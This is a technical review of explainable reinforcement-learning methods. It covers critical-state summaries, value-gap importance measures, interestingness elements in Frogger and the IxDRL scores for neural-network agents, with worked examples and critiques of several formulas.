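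Participants who saw the wrong action trusted the policy less than those who saw the correct set, were less willing to use it, and were more likely to think it needed their help (p < 0.0001 for all three). They also took control significantly more often in one weakly critical situation, and the difference was borderline in one of the two critical situations (p = 0.05). False positives and false negatives did not significantly reduce trust. Participants who saw them took control somewhat more often in the two critical situations, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

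Almost half of the participants who saw the correct set still took control in a critical situation, although they had watched the policy handle similar ones. The study therefore provides good evidence that people respond to a visible mistake, but little evidence that they notice a missing state. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to reveal what a policy has failed to learn. To notice a missing state, users must know the task well and infer which other states the policy would treat as critical. Huang and colleagues call this the main drawback of their approach.

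#### The driving study

A second study used two trained policies for steering a car in a highway simulation. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 time-steps on average. The other had trained for 3,000 and crashed only slightly more often, once every 640, but it failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Huang and colleagues took the most critical 10 per cent of states from 10,000 time-steps of each policy's driving, grouped similar ones into ten clusters, and showed the most critical state from each cluster.

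Sixty people saw either these critical states, ten randomly chosen states, or one minute of continuous driving. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also rated the worse policy as less trustworthy, but that difference was not statistically significant.

People who saw critical states were also less likely than people in the other two groups to take control of either policy. This may be an improvement for the better policy, but the worse one failed in some of the test situations, so the clips may have reassured people too much about it.

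### Other meanings of "critical"

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists eight works that summarise a policy through critical states, a term that many of them define differently. Rupprecht and colleagues (2020) generate new states to meet a goal set by the user. For example, a user could ask for states where the agent gives a high value to braking and check whether braking makes sense there. This can expose weaknesses that never appear in the recorded runs.

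Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020) look for landmarks, which are milestones the agent tries to reach on the way to its goal. Dinu and colleagues (2020) redistribute a delayed reward to the earlier events that contributed to it, and present the policy as a sequence of those events. Kazak and colleagues (2019) check a policy against a formal requirement and show the user a state that violates it. Other researchers select the experiences that most influenced training.

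A moment can be important under one of these definitions but not another. For the frog, the log is a landmark and has high state importance. The grassy bank is also a landmark, but its state importance is low because a wasted step there does little harm. An early drowning might have shaped the policy more than any other experience, even though the trained frog may never return to that spot.

The survey also describes an approach that identifies critical states during training. Jacq and colleagues (2022) give the agent a default policy and have it learn when overriding the default is worthwhile. The states where it overrides are the critical ones. This approach compares overriding the default with leaving it in charge, which is more meaningful than a comparison with the worst action. However, someone has to supply a sensible default before training starts.

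### Objections to value gaps

Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure is sensitive to the number of available actions. With many actions, the worst is often one that no sensible agent would consider. Suppose a designer adds a self-destruct button worth −1,000 in every state. Best minus worst is now 1,050 for state A and 1,040 for state B, so A overtakes B even though neither situation has become more or less delicate. The measure now equals the state's value plus 1,000, so a summary based on it would show the agent's most promising moments.

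Amir and Amir suggest the variance of the action values, or regret, as possible remedies. Variance does not solve this problem, because with the button added the standard deviation is still higher in A (about 419) than in B (about 403). Best minus mean does better here, at 212 for A and 247 for B. Best minus second best is unaffected by the button, but it can't distinguish A from B. It would also give a score of zero to any state where two buttons perform the same best action. A designer therefore has to examine the list of actions before choosing a measure, and may need to merge duplicates or remove absurd options.

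The calculation also relies on the agent's own estimates. If a poorly trained agent wrongly values B's disastrous action at 37, B's importance falls from 190 to 5 and the state may disappear from the summary. The viewer would then miss the danger because the agent hadn't learned about it. Amir and Amir recognise that weak agents may overlook states that people consider important, and propose combining importance scores from several agents. This could help if at least one of them has learned about the danger. But *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that value estimates are inexact and hard to compare between agents. An agent trained with every reward multiplied by ten would have importance scores ten times as large, so the scores would need rescaling first.

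Huang and colleagues use the same dependence on the agent's estimates, since users are supposed to take a missing critical state as a warning. The Pong study suggests that few users would do so.

Value gaps can also miss mistakes that build up slowly. A car that makes many steering decisions a second can recover from almost any single error, so the gap may stay small even as the car drifts towards a barrier. Amir and Amir suggest computing importance over a whole trajectory. This would help detect slow mistakes if the calculation compared actions sustained over time, such as holding the wrong course for two seconds.

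Even an accurate importance score doesn't measure how often a situation arises. Amir and colleagues say that importance alone is not sufficient and recommend also considering how likely each state is. In their example, a search-and-rescue robot's summary might consist largely of narrow escapes from collapsing buildings. An operator would learn how the robot avoids being trapped, but not how it deals with a fire or with victims spread across several locations.

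## Choosing moments from the agent's record of experience

A record of the agent's experience shows how often each situation arises, which state importance does not. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection*, Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio (2019) proposed searching that record for interestingness elements at three levels: the task, the agent's interaction with it, and combinations of the two. They wanted the results to show what an agent has learned, justify its decisions, reveal its preferences, and identify moments when it needs advice. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) gave the formulas and tested four types of analysis on users: frequency, execution certainty, transition value and sequences.

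### What the agent records

Most of the data comes from three counters. The number of times the agent has been in state s is n(s), the number of times it took action a there is n(s,a), and the number of times that action led to state s′ is n(s,a,s′). Dividing one count by another gives an estimated transition probability:

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}$$

If the frog has hopped north from the bank 200 times and landed on the log 160 times, the estimated probability of landing on the log is 0.8. Keeping these counts adds little overhead and doesn't change how the agent learns. The analyses also use Q and V, which a Q-learning agent already has.

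The user decides which period the record covers. Training data contains signs of what was hard to learn and mistakes the agent made while exploring. Test data, collected after training, better represents the finished policy. Sequeira and Gervasio analysed both, with 2,000 training games and 2,000 test games per agent. They took clips only from the test games so that viewers would not mistake exploratory errors for lasting limitations.

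They built three agents with different strengths. The "optimised" agent saw cars at a moderate distance. The "high-vision" agent saw them from more than twice as far away and crossed the road so cautiously that it often ran out of moves. The "fear-water" agent saw as far as the optimised one but received a reward of −10,000 instead of −200 for drowning. It never drowned in its 2,000 test games. A record of only those games would show the frog refusing to jump onto logs but include no drownings to explain why, whereas the training games include the period when it learned to avoid the river.

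The analysis found the following numbers of elements for each agent:

| Element | Cut-off | Optimised | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations | at least 15,000 visits | 18 | 19 | 14 |
| Infrequent situations | at most 150 visits | 8 | 20 | 35 |
| Certain executions | evenness of 0.1 or less | 33 | 10 | 2 |
| Uncertain executions | evenness of 0.85 or more | 8 | 13 | 14 |
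| Local maxima | – | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Local minima | – | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Likely sequences to a maximum | – | 28 | 8 | 6 |

### Frequent and infrequent situations

Frequency analysis ranks states by n(s), the number of times the agent visited each one, and selects those above or below a cut-off, or the top or bottom k. It can also use counts of actions and transitions to find a rare action in a common state, or a rare result of a common action. Frequent situations show the agent's typical behaviour. Infrequent ones can reveal a lack of experience and are natural points for an agent to ask a person for guidance.

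A low count can have several causes. Sequeira and Gervasio mention places that are hard to reach (such as a remote corner of a maze), situations so harmful that the agent learned to avoid them, and environments that keep producing new situations. An agent's preferred route can be another cause. Their high-vision agent was rarely on a log near the left edge of the screen because it preferred to cross the road on the right and therefore reached the river on that side. A viewer who saw a clip of this situation might wrongly conclude that the agent had trouble with logs.

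Counts also depend on how the agent represents the world. The Frogger agents label both clear road and clear grass "empty", so moments with different dangers can share a count. But if the designers added a feature with ten equally common values, such as the speed of the nearest log, each count would fall to about a tenth and some ordinary moments would drop below the cut-off for rarity. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), which is about systems that choose what to learn next, makes the general point that when there are more possible objects than a system could ever encounter, any measure of rarity depends completely on how the system groups them. Raw counts are therefore of little use for an agent whose input is camera images, since almost every image is new.

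### Certain and uncertain executions

Execution certainty measures how consistently the agent acts in a given state. The analysis first calculates the share of visits on which the agent took each action, p(a) = n(s,a)/n(s). It then calculates the evenness of those shares:

$$\xi(s)=-\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{a:\,p(a)>0}p(a)\ln p(a)$$

N is the number of available actions, which is four in Frogger. The negated sum is the entropy of the shares, and dividing it by ln N rescales it to the range 0 to 1.

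Suppose the frog goes north on 70 per cent of its visits to a state and takes each of the other three actions on 10 per cent. Going north contributes 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250 to the entropy, and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230. The total is 0.940, and dividing by ln 4 = 1.386 gives an evenness of about 0.68. If the shares are instead 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.168 and the evenness is about 0.12.

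Under the cut-offs in the Frogger study, some states are neither certain nor uncertain. Even a frog that chooses the same action 97 times in 100 just misses being certain. A frog that divides its choices equally between two actions scores 0.5, and one that divides them equally among three scores 0.79. Only a state in which the frog uses all four actions can reach 0.85, the cut-off for uncertainty. A frog that hops into traffic half the time and retreats the other half therefore doesn't count as uncertain, although a viewer who saw both would probably think it was.

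Sequeira and Gervasio intend uncertain executions to show where an agent should ask for help or needs more training. For example, an agent commanding a group of fighters might spread its choices more evenly when it meets a larger enemy force than it met in training. Executions in which the agent is certain should show what it has learned well. The optimised agent was certain in most river situations and least certain when cars trapped it near the edges of the road. The fear-water agent was certain only about when to avoid cars and very uncertain on logs.

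However, an agent can act consistently by making the same mistake every time, and inconsistency can be harmless. On the three-row bank described earlier, all four moves had the same value, so a frog that chose among them at random would score 1, the maximum, even though its choice made no difference.

Combining training and test data can mislead a viewer who takes evenness as a measure of the finished agent's confidence. Suppose the frog meets a state 1,000 times in training, taking each action equally often, and 1,000 times in testing, always going north. Its combined shares are 0.625 for north and 0.125 for each of the others, which gives an evenness of 0.77, while the test games alone would give 0. Sequeira and Gervasio defend the combined figure because it preserves evidence of which situations were hard to learn. They also suggest calculating evenness from the policy's own probabilities,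 or from its action values, rescaled to sum to one. If an agent's recorded behaviour is highly deterministic, the analysis will find no uncertain executions.

### Local minima and maxima of value

Transition-value analysis compares a state with the states that have followed it. Let T(s) be the set of all next states in the record, whichever action led to them. Then:

$$s \text{ is a local minimum if } V(s)\le V(s') \text{ for every } s'\in T(s)$$

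$$s \text{ is a local maximum if } V(s)\ge V(s') \text{ for every } s'\in T(s)$$

Maxima are supposed to be situations the agent has learned to favour, where a viewer can see it performing well by its own standards. Minima are supposed to be adverse situations, where a viewer can see how it copes with difficulty. For the optimised agent, the maxima were states where the frog stood on a log facing a lilypad. The minima were the bottom corners of the screen and the position where a new frog starts after the last one dies or reaches a lilypad.

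A local minimum in value can be a safe state. In the small game from the first section, the frog starts on the bank, which has a value of 4,498.1. From there it can only stay on the grass or hop onto the log, which has a value of 4,999, so the bank is a local minimum. The frog is safe there, and the value is lower only because the prize is further away. Sequeira and Gervasio found that minima often coincided with poor play and maxima with good play, but they say more experiments are needed to establish all the situations in which each can occur.

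The definitions also ignore how often each transition happens. A single transition to a less valuable state stops a state from being a minimum, even after thousands of visits without one. By contrast, a state that the agent has visited only once has one recorded next state, so it must be a minimum, a maximum or both. Rarely visited states therefore qualify more easily than frequently visited ones.

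The starting values of Q can make this worse. For the optimised and high-vision agents, Sequeira and Gervasio set every action value to 5,000 before training, which encourages an agent to try every action, because untried ones look attractive. An action the agent never tries keeps that value. In the small game, 5,000 is more than the log is worth, so a state with even one untried action could be mistaken for a maximum. Checking n(s,a) for every action before accepting a maximum would prevent this error.

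If the agent assigns similarly high values to all states, the analysis can't usefully separate minima from maxima. States with exactly equal values satisfy both definitions.

### Likely sequences from a minimum to a maximum

The framework also looks for paths between notable states, to show strategies as well as single moments. It builds a graph in which each state is a node and each recorded transition is a link, then searches for the most likely path from a chosen starting state to each possible end state. In the user study, paths ran from a local minimum to a local maximum, to show the agent getting out of difficulty and reaching something it values.

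In shortened notation, the article's formula for the probability of a path of n steps is:

$$p(s_0,s_n)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\hat\pi_t\,\hat P_t$$

For step t, π̂ₜ is the share of visits to the current state on which the agent took that step's action, and P̂ₜ is the estimated probability that the action leads to the next state on the path. Each term is therefore the probability that the agent takes the action and ends up in the next state. Without π̂ₜ, a path the agent never chooses could get a high score.

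Adding the terms together doesn't give a probability. For three steps with a probability of 0.8 each, the sum is 2.4, although no probability can exceed 1. The steps all have to happen, so the correct calculation multiplies them:

$$0.8\times0.8\times0.8=0.512$$

A sum also favours longer paths. Ten steps with probability 0.3 each add up to 3.0, which is more than 2.4, but the chance of completing all ten is about six in a million. The article describes the search as finding the most likely path, so the sum is probably a notation error. Code that follows the formula as printed could select long, very unlikely detours.

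The search uses a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network. Giving each step of probability p a length of −ln p makes likelier steps shorter. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the shortest path is the one with the highest product of probabilities. For example, a step with a probability of 0.8 has a length of 0.223. Three such steps have a total length of 0.669, and e raised to the power −0.669 gives their product, 0.512. Since p is never greater than 1, no length is negative, as the algorithm requires.

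After finding the best path to each maximum, the framework picks the maximum with the highest p × V, the path's probability times the state's value. A path with a probability of 0.512 to a state worth 4,999 scores about 2,559, while a path with a probability of 0.9 to a state worth 2,000 scores only 1,800. This rule fails when values are negative. If the fear-water agent never reached a lilypad in training, all its rewards were negative and none of its values can be above zero. Suppose two of its maxima are worth −100, and it reaches one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with a probability of 0.1. They score −90 and −10, so the rule picks the less likely one. Adding a constant to every value would avoid this, but the size of the constant would affect how the rule weighs probability against value.

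Sequences show purposeful behaviour without making the user watch entire games. Users can also choose their own starting and end states, for example to compare the agent's route with one they expected it to take. However, sequences that must end at a maximum tend to show the agent succeeding, and a viewer could watch several without learning how often the frog drowns on the way. The most likely path can also be rare, since 20 steps with a probability of 0.9 each have only a 12 per cent chance of all happening. The calculation also assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The Frogger agents can't observe the logs' speed, so a path assembled from transitions in different games may never have occurred in any one of them.

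### The elements that users did not see

Sequeira and Gervasio tested only some of the framework's elements with users in the 2020 study because there were too many to test them all. They chose elements that describe an agent's overall behaviour and left out all task-level elements.

At the task level, transition certainty applies the evenness formula to the states that follow an action. If hopping north from a state leads to many different states about equally often, the transition is uncertain. The high-vision agent had 20 uncertain transitions, compared with nine for the optimised agent and five for the fear-water agent. Its main problem was hopping north into an apparently empty lane near the left edge of the road. The analysis had found a blind spot in the agent's otherwise excellent vision, because most cars enter from that side and the frog can't see beyond the edge of the screen.

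Reward outliers are state-action pairs with an average reward far above or below the agent's overall average, by at least 2.5 standard deviations in the Frogger analysis. Averages can hide occasional large penalties. A hop that drowns the frog one time in five has an average immediate reward of −41, which may not stand out, even though each drowning gives a reward of −200. The record also includes only rewards the agent has received, so an agent that has never reached a lilypad has no data on the game's largest reward.

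At the interaction level, two overall statistics describe how widely an agent has explored. Coverage is the proportion of possible states it has visited, and dispersion is how even those visits were. The optimised agent visited 348 distinct states and the fear-water agent 194. The article lists the optimised agent's coverage as 9 per cent, but 348 out of 1,296 possible states would be about 27 per cent.

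The framework also searches the record for features that often appear together, such as a log to the north and water to the east. It measures the strength of an association with the Jaccard index, which is the number of time-steps when all the features appear divided by the number when at least one does. It then derives if-then rules using lift, which is how often two sets of features occur together divided by how often they would by chance. A lift of 1 means no association, so the study's cut-off of 0.8 admits some rules whose two sets of features occur together less often than chance would predict. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the rules could provide causal explanations. Lift alone can't show causation, because it measures only co-occurrence and has the same value if the two sides of a rule are swapped.

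Recency analysis finds situations the agent has not met for a long time. In Frogger, it selected those last seen in roughly the first 40 per cent of the record. Half of the games were training games, so these situations probably never came up in testing. The fear-water agent had 16 of them, and the optimised agent had two. They may be rare by chance, or the agent may have learned to avoid them.

Value outliers are actions that the agent rates unusually high or low. Prediction outliers are actions for which its value estimate has been unusually far from, or close to, the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. Sequeira and Gervasio propose prediction outliers as a sign of which situations are hard or easy to learn, and suggest that a user who sees the hard ones might decide that the agent needs more training before deployment.

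An agent with large prediction errors can still play well. The mean prediction error was 270 for the optimised agent, 196 for the high-vision agent and only 30 for the fear-water agent, which played worst. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute the larger errors to the extreme situations the better agents met, where the right action made the difference between a very high and a very low reward. The starting values may also have contributed, because the two better agents began with every estimate at 5,000 and had to correct most of them.

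Errors can also persist at places the agent has learned to avoid. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) used prediction error to build a signal for people who teach robots. They argue that interestingness measures are concepts for experts, whereas an ordinary teacher may see a robot fail repeatedly and wrongly conclude that it isn't learning. Their signal is the average size of the error over the last five time-steps, whether the result was better or worse than expected. They tested it on a simulated cleaning robot that received rewards for cleaning up dirt and reaching an exit, and a penalty for breaking vases.

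As the robot learned, the signal faded almost everywhere but stayed high at the vases, because the robot rarely touched them and so had few chances to correct its estimates. At the simulation's learning rate of 0.1, each visit removes about a tenth of the error if the target stays the same, so 59 per cent remains after five visits. Hilpert and colleagues regard the lingering signal as a useful marker of danger, though they have not yet tested whether teachers understand it. In a summary, it could make a viewer think that the robot has trouble with vases when it reliably avoids them.

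Some errors persist because the environment is random. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* distinguishes uncertainty that learning can reduce from randomness that it can't. A single average error combines the two. Tracking the error through training helps, since a steady fall means that the agent is learning. But Sequeira and Gervasio note that if the error doesn't fall, either learning has failed or the environment is unpredictable.

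At the level that combines analyses, variance outliers are meant to identify risky states, where an action might lead to something much better or much worse. For each action, the formula takes the absolute difference between V(s) and the value of each recorded next state, then calculates the variance of those differences. It averages these variances over actions, weighted by how often the agent took each one. As printed, the formula misses risks where the possible gain and loss are equal. If a state is worth 2,000 and an action leads to either 2,500 or 1,500, both absolute differences are 500, so their variance is zero. Using signed differences would fix the problem.

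### Contradictions and the alternative an observer expected

Contradiction analysis comes closer than any other part of the framework to representing the observer. It identifies situations where the agent's behaviour is likely to conflict with what a person expected, so that the system can infer the person's foil (the behaviour they expected instead) without asking them.

The simpler version compares the agent's local maxima with a list of goals from the designer and reports any maximum not on the list. In Frogger, the designers expected every maximum to have a lilypad straight ahead. The optimised and high-vision agents had no unexpected goals, but all three of the fear-water agent's maxima were unexpected. Its most valued state had water to the north, a car to the south, nothing to the east and the edge of the screen to the west. The comparison identifies the agent's problem more directly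 than any element that users saw, but it works only if someone can list the goals in advance.

The other version compares rewards with values. For each state, it rescales the average immediate rewards of the actions so that they sum to one, giving a distribution R, and does the same with the action values to give a distribution U. It then measures how far apart the two are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

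$$\mathrm{JSD}(R,U)=\tfrac12\sum_a R(a)\log_2\frac{R(a)}{M(a)}+\tfrac12\sum_a U(a)\log_2\frac{U(a)}{M(a)}$$

where M is the average of R and U. The result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose a robot can pick up a nearby coin or walk towards an exit. If the coin has 90 per cent of the immediate reward but only 10 per cent of the value, the divergence is 0.53. An observer might expect the robot to take the coin, so the system treats that as the foil and can respond by showing that the walk leads to something better.

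Sequeira and Gervasio do not specify how to rescale negative rewards. If two actions earn −1 and −201, dividing each by their total gives the worse action a share of more than 99 per cent. An implementer would need another method, such as subtracting the lowest reward from each one before dividing.

A more basic problem is the assumption that people expect the action with the highest immediate reward. On the bank in Frogger, every move earns −1, so no foil has a higher immediate reward than the others. The divergence is therefore close to zero, even though a viewer may have expected a particular move.

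*Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) provides some evidence about how people choose foils. It compared three possible influences on which alternative people think a questioner has in mind: what seemed likely beforehand, what is most similar to the actual event, and what seems in hindsight could have happened instead. Hindsight had the strongest association with people's choices. In one scenario, Sally opens a window in a hot room where Frank is also present. People can infer from her action that she is hot too or wants to help Frank, which makes turning on the air conditioning the most likely alternative. Similarly, a viewer may expect the frog to go forward, but after seeing it retreat, notice an approaching car and wonder why the frog didn't step sideways. A foil calculated from average rewards can't change in response to what the viewer has just seen.

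Two other papers handle an unstated foil in different ways. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) predicts what the person would have chosen and uses that as the foil. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which is about agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, avoids guessing. If the user doesn't name an alternative, the answer includes every reason that applies to at least one valid foil, defined as another action the agent could have started with at the same choice point. In the paper's coffee example, an agent that fetches its own card instead of someone else's can give two reasons: its own card is available, and it prefers to use that one. Combining reasons makes the answer longer, and the method requires an explicit structure of goals and options, which a table of action values doesn't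 contain.

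## Measuring interestingness in agents built on neural networks

Visit counts work in Frogger, where states recur, but not for an agent that learns from screen images, because almost every image is new. In Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, the agent receives four consecutive greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels. These frames contain 28,224 pixel values, and a change in any one of them creates a new state.

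The counting formulas still produce answers when every state has a count of one, but the answers are useless. All states tie for rarity. A single visit records a single action, so evenness is zero and the agent's execution looks certain in every state. Every state also qualifies as a local minimum or maximum.

Sequeira and Gervasio designed IxDRL to get around this by using the outputs of the agent's neural networks instead of counts. A network can produce an estimate for an observation it has never received, and similar observations usually lead to similar estimates. The toolkit runs a trained agent many times and records the networks' outputs at each time-step, along with the observation, action and reward. It then turns them into up to seven scores, or dimensions, each meant to lie between −1 and 1.

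| Dimension | What it is meant to reveal | Learning algorithm required |
|---|---|---|
| Value | How close the agent is to its goals | Any that learns state values |
| Goal Conduciveness | How fast it is approaching or leaving them | Any that learns state values |
| Incongruity | Results that differ from the agent's estimates | Any that learns state values |
| Confidence | How strongly the agent favours some actions | One with a policy that assigns probabilities to actions |
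| Riskiness | Where a wrong action would be costly | Ideally one that learns action values; otherwise one that learns action probabilities |
| Stochasticity | Randomness in the environment | One that learns a distribution of possible results |
| Familiarity | How much relevant experience the agent has | One that learns several models of the environment |

Not all seven scores measure competence, although Sequeira and Gervasio describe each one that way. A high Riskiness score, for example, means that the situation is delicate, and a competent agent may handle it well.

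### Scores based on state values

The Value score places a state within the range of values that the agent assigned during its recorded runs:

$$\mathcal V(t)=2\bar V(s_t)-1,\qquad \bar V(s)=\frac{V(s)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}$$

Here V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest values across all time-steps of all traces. If they are 0 and 100, a state with a value of 60 scores 0.2. A single recorded state with a value of 200 would lower that score to −0.4, although the first state had not changed. Because each agent has its own range, the score can't show which of two agents is in the better position. The range also comes from completed runs, whereas Sequeira and Gervasio want every score to be available while the agent is acting, so a live version would have to use the range from earlier runs.

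Goal Conduciveness measures how quickly the rescaled value is changing:

$$\mathcal G(t)=\sin\!\left(\arctan\!\left(\rho\,\frac{d\bar V}{dt}\right)\right)$$

The sine and arctangent map any slope to a score between −1 and 1. Sequeira and Gervasio set the multiplier ρ to 100, so a steady rise of 0.1 per cent of the value range per time-step scores 0.10, a rise of 1 per cent scores 0.71 and a rise of 5 per cent scores 0.98, with larger changes almost indistinguishable. Sequeira and Gervasio regard falling values as especially interesting, and suggest that large changes may indicate outside events that an operator didn't expect.

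The toolkit estimates the slope from the three most recent values with a standard formula:

$$\frac{d\bar V}{dt}\approx\frac{3\bar V(s_t)-4\bar V(s_{t-1})+\bar V(s_{t-2})}{2}$$

This formula suits smooth curves but gives a misleading score after a sudden jump. Suppose the rescaled value is flat at 0.5, jumps to 0.6 when the agent gains reinforcements, and stays there. Goal Conduciveness is 1.00 at the jump, −0.98 one time-step later and 0 after that. A search for low scores would therefore select the moment just after the agent's situation improved. Subtracting the previous value from the current one would avoid this error.

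Value can also fall for a harmless reason, because it covers only future rewards. An agent that has just collected a prize has less left to collect. Incongruity allows for this by including the reward:

$$\mathcal I(t)=\frac{r_t+\gamma V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1})}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$$

The numerator is the temporal-difference error, which is the prediction error from the Frogger analysis calculated with state values. The error is positive when things go better than the agent estimated and negative when they go worse. The denominator is the range of rewards in the task.

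When every hop succeeds, the error for the frog's move from bank to log is −1 + 0.9 × 4,999 − 4,498.1 = 0. If the frog drowns one time in five, the bank is worth about 3,558. A successful hop then gives an error of about +940, and a drowning gives about −3,759. Dividing these errors by the reward range of 5,200 gives scores of 0.18 and −0.72.

The average of those two scores, weighted by how often each result occurs, is zero. This is true of any accurate value estimate, however random the environment, because the good and bad surprises cancel out. So an average Incongruity near zero is weak evidence that an agent's situations are predictable. The average absolute error would be a better test.

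Dividing by the reward range also fails to keep the score between −1 and 1. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per time-step while it stands and nothing once it falls, and the discount factor is 0.99. Standing is worth about 100 and the reward range is 1, so an unexpected fall has an Incongruity of about −100.

### Scores based on action probabilities

Confidence uses the same evenness formula as the Frogger analysis, but takes the probabilities directly from the policy network:

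$$\mathcal C(t)=1-2J(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))$$

J is the evenness of the probabilities, so Confidence is 1 when the policy always picks the same action and −1 when it picks all actions equally often. For continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies, the toolkit replaces J with a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are. Sequeira and Gervasio use low scores, like uncertain executions in Frogger, to find where an agent needs help.

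Suppose a policy assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to four actions. Their evenness is 0.678, so Confidence is 1 − 2 × 0.678 = −0.36. The agent scores as unconfident even though it takes one action 70 per cent of the time. To reach zero, it would have to take that action about 81 per cent of the time, with the rest divided equally among the other three. A policy that splits its choices equally between two actions and ignores the other two also scores zero, so this measure rates it as more confident than the policy that takes one action 70 per cent of the time.

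A person might well disagree with the confidence scores, because evenness measures how much of the list of actions the policy still uses, whereas people may judge confidence by how far the policy's first choice is ahead of its second. IxDRL calculates something close to that gap under the name Riskiness.

#### What Riskiness measures without action values

Sequeira and Gervasio define Riskiness as the impact of the worst-case scenario. They write that the best way to compute it is to subtract the worst action's value from the best action's, which is state importance. Policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust action probabilities directly, don't normally learn a value for each action. For these, the toolkit's authors give a substitute:

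$$\mathcal R(t)=2\Big(\max_{a_1}\pi(a_1\mid s_t)-\max_{a_2\neq a_1}\pi(a_2\mid s_t)\Big)-1$$

The formula compares the probabilities of the two most likely actions. In the example above, it gives 2 × (0.7 − 0.1) − 1 = 0.2, so the same policy output is unconfident but moderately risky. A policy that splits its probability equally between two actions scores −1, the minimum.

The substitution changes the meaning of the score, because action values estimate consequences while action probabilities describe only what the agent tends to do. The two states used earlier to compare value gaps show the difference. All four actions in state A have similar values, while one of the four in state B is disastrous. Suppose again that the policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/10). The last row shows the frog on the three-row bank, where all four moves are equally good but the agent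 always goes south.

| Situation | Best minus worst action value | Confidence | Riskiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 5 | −0.98 | −0.89 |
| State B | 190 | −0.56 | −0.85 |
| Frog on the three-row bank | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without action values, Riskiness measures decisiveness. State B contains a disastrous action, yet its Riskiness is barely higher than state A's. As with entropy, making that action even worse would hardly change the score. The frog gets the highest possible score in a place where none of its actions matter.

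Sequeira and Gervasio expect this version to resemble Confidence, but hope it can also identify states where one action is particularly undesirable. The printed formula is poorly suited to this because it doesn't use the probability of the least likely action. Subtracting the lowest probability instead of the second highest would be closer to their stated aim, although it would still not measure the consequences of actions.

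An earlier paper on a StarCraft II agent supports the expected resemblance between Confidence and Riskiness. In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) sorted the agent's runs into seven clusters and listed the average scores for each. The Confidence and Riskiness averages never differ by more than 0.13 within a cluster, and their correlation across clusters is above 0.99, so the two scores provided almost the same information for this agent.

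### Randomness and lack of experience

Prediction errors alone can't separate randomness in the environment from a lack of experience. IxDRL has a separate score for each.

Stochasticity is for randomness. Most value-based algorithms learn one number for each action, the average future reward. Distributional algorithms learn how likely each of many possible totals is. The toolkit measures the spread of that distribution for each action a with an index D_a, then averages a rescaled version over the actions:

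$$\mathcal S(t)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\Big(1-4\,\lvert D_a-0.5\rvert\Big),\qquad D_a=\frac{2}{K-1}\sum_{k}\min(c_k,\,1-c_k)$$

K is the number of possible totals, and c_k is the probability of getting the kth lowest total or less. The index is 0 when one total is certain, about 0.5 when all totals are equally likely, and 1 when half the probability is on the lowest total and half on the highest.

After rescaling, a certain outcome scores −1, as it should, and an even spread over 51 totals scores 0.96. But a coin toss between the best and worst possible totals also scores −1, so the formula as printed doesn't separate the most extreme gamble from a certain outcome. Using 2D − 1 would put the two at opposite ends of the scale.

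Familiarity comes closest to replacing the visit count. It requires an ensemble, which is a set of models that each learn to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. Each model trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. Where the agent has plenty of experience, the samples lead to similar predictions. Where it has little, the models have to extrapolate and tend to disagree. The score falls as their disagreement grows:

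$$\mathcal F(t)=1-\frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} d\big(\hat s^{\,i}_{t+1},\hat s^{\,j}_{t+1}\big)$$

M is the number of models, ŝⁱ is model i's prediction of the next state, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. With five models and a distance of 0.1 between each pair of predictions, Familiarity is 0.84. The sum includes each model's zero distance from itself, so even complete disagreement among five models gives −0.6 instead of −1.

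Sequeira and Gervasio use cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores how large the numbers are. If every position and velocity one model predicts is ten times what another model predicts, the distance between the two predictions is zero. A distance that also reflects size would detect this disagreement.

### The three agents

Sequeira and Gervasio tried the toolkit on three agents, which they deliberately trained to less than optimal performance, and recorded 1,000 traces of each:

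- **Breakout.** This agent learned distributions of action values over two million time-steps. A trace ended whenever it lost one of its five lives. Its mean score per trace was 110 ± 143, and it often got stuck bouncing the ball through empty space with a few bricks left.
- **Hopper.** This agent controls a simulated one-legged robot by applying forces at three joints. It learned from an ensemble of models over 150,000 time-steps and performed consistently well, with a mean reward of 3,415 ± 105.
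- **StarCraft II.** This agent commands a force that has to destroy an enemy command centre. Capturing one kind of building on the way can provide siege tanks, while another can provide Banshees, aircraft that the command centre's defenders cannot shoot down. The agent destroyed the command centre in 36 per cent of traces, lost all its units in 25 per cent and ran out of time in the rest.

Only Hopper's algorithm provided all seven dimensions. Breakout lacked Familiarity, and StarCraft II lacked both Familiarity and Stochasticity. This left the two agents that observed large grids of pixels or map locations, where visit counts are least useful, without any measure of inexperience. A designer could train an ensemble separately on an agent's recorded experience, but this would take extra computation.

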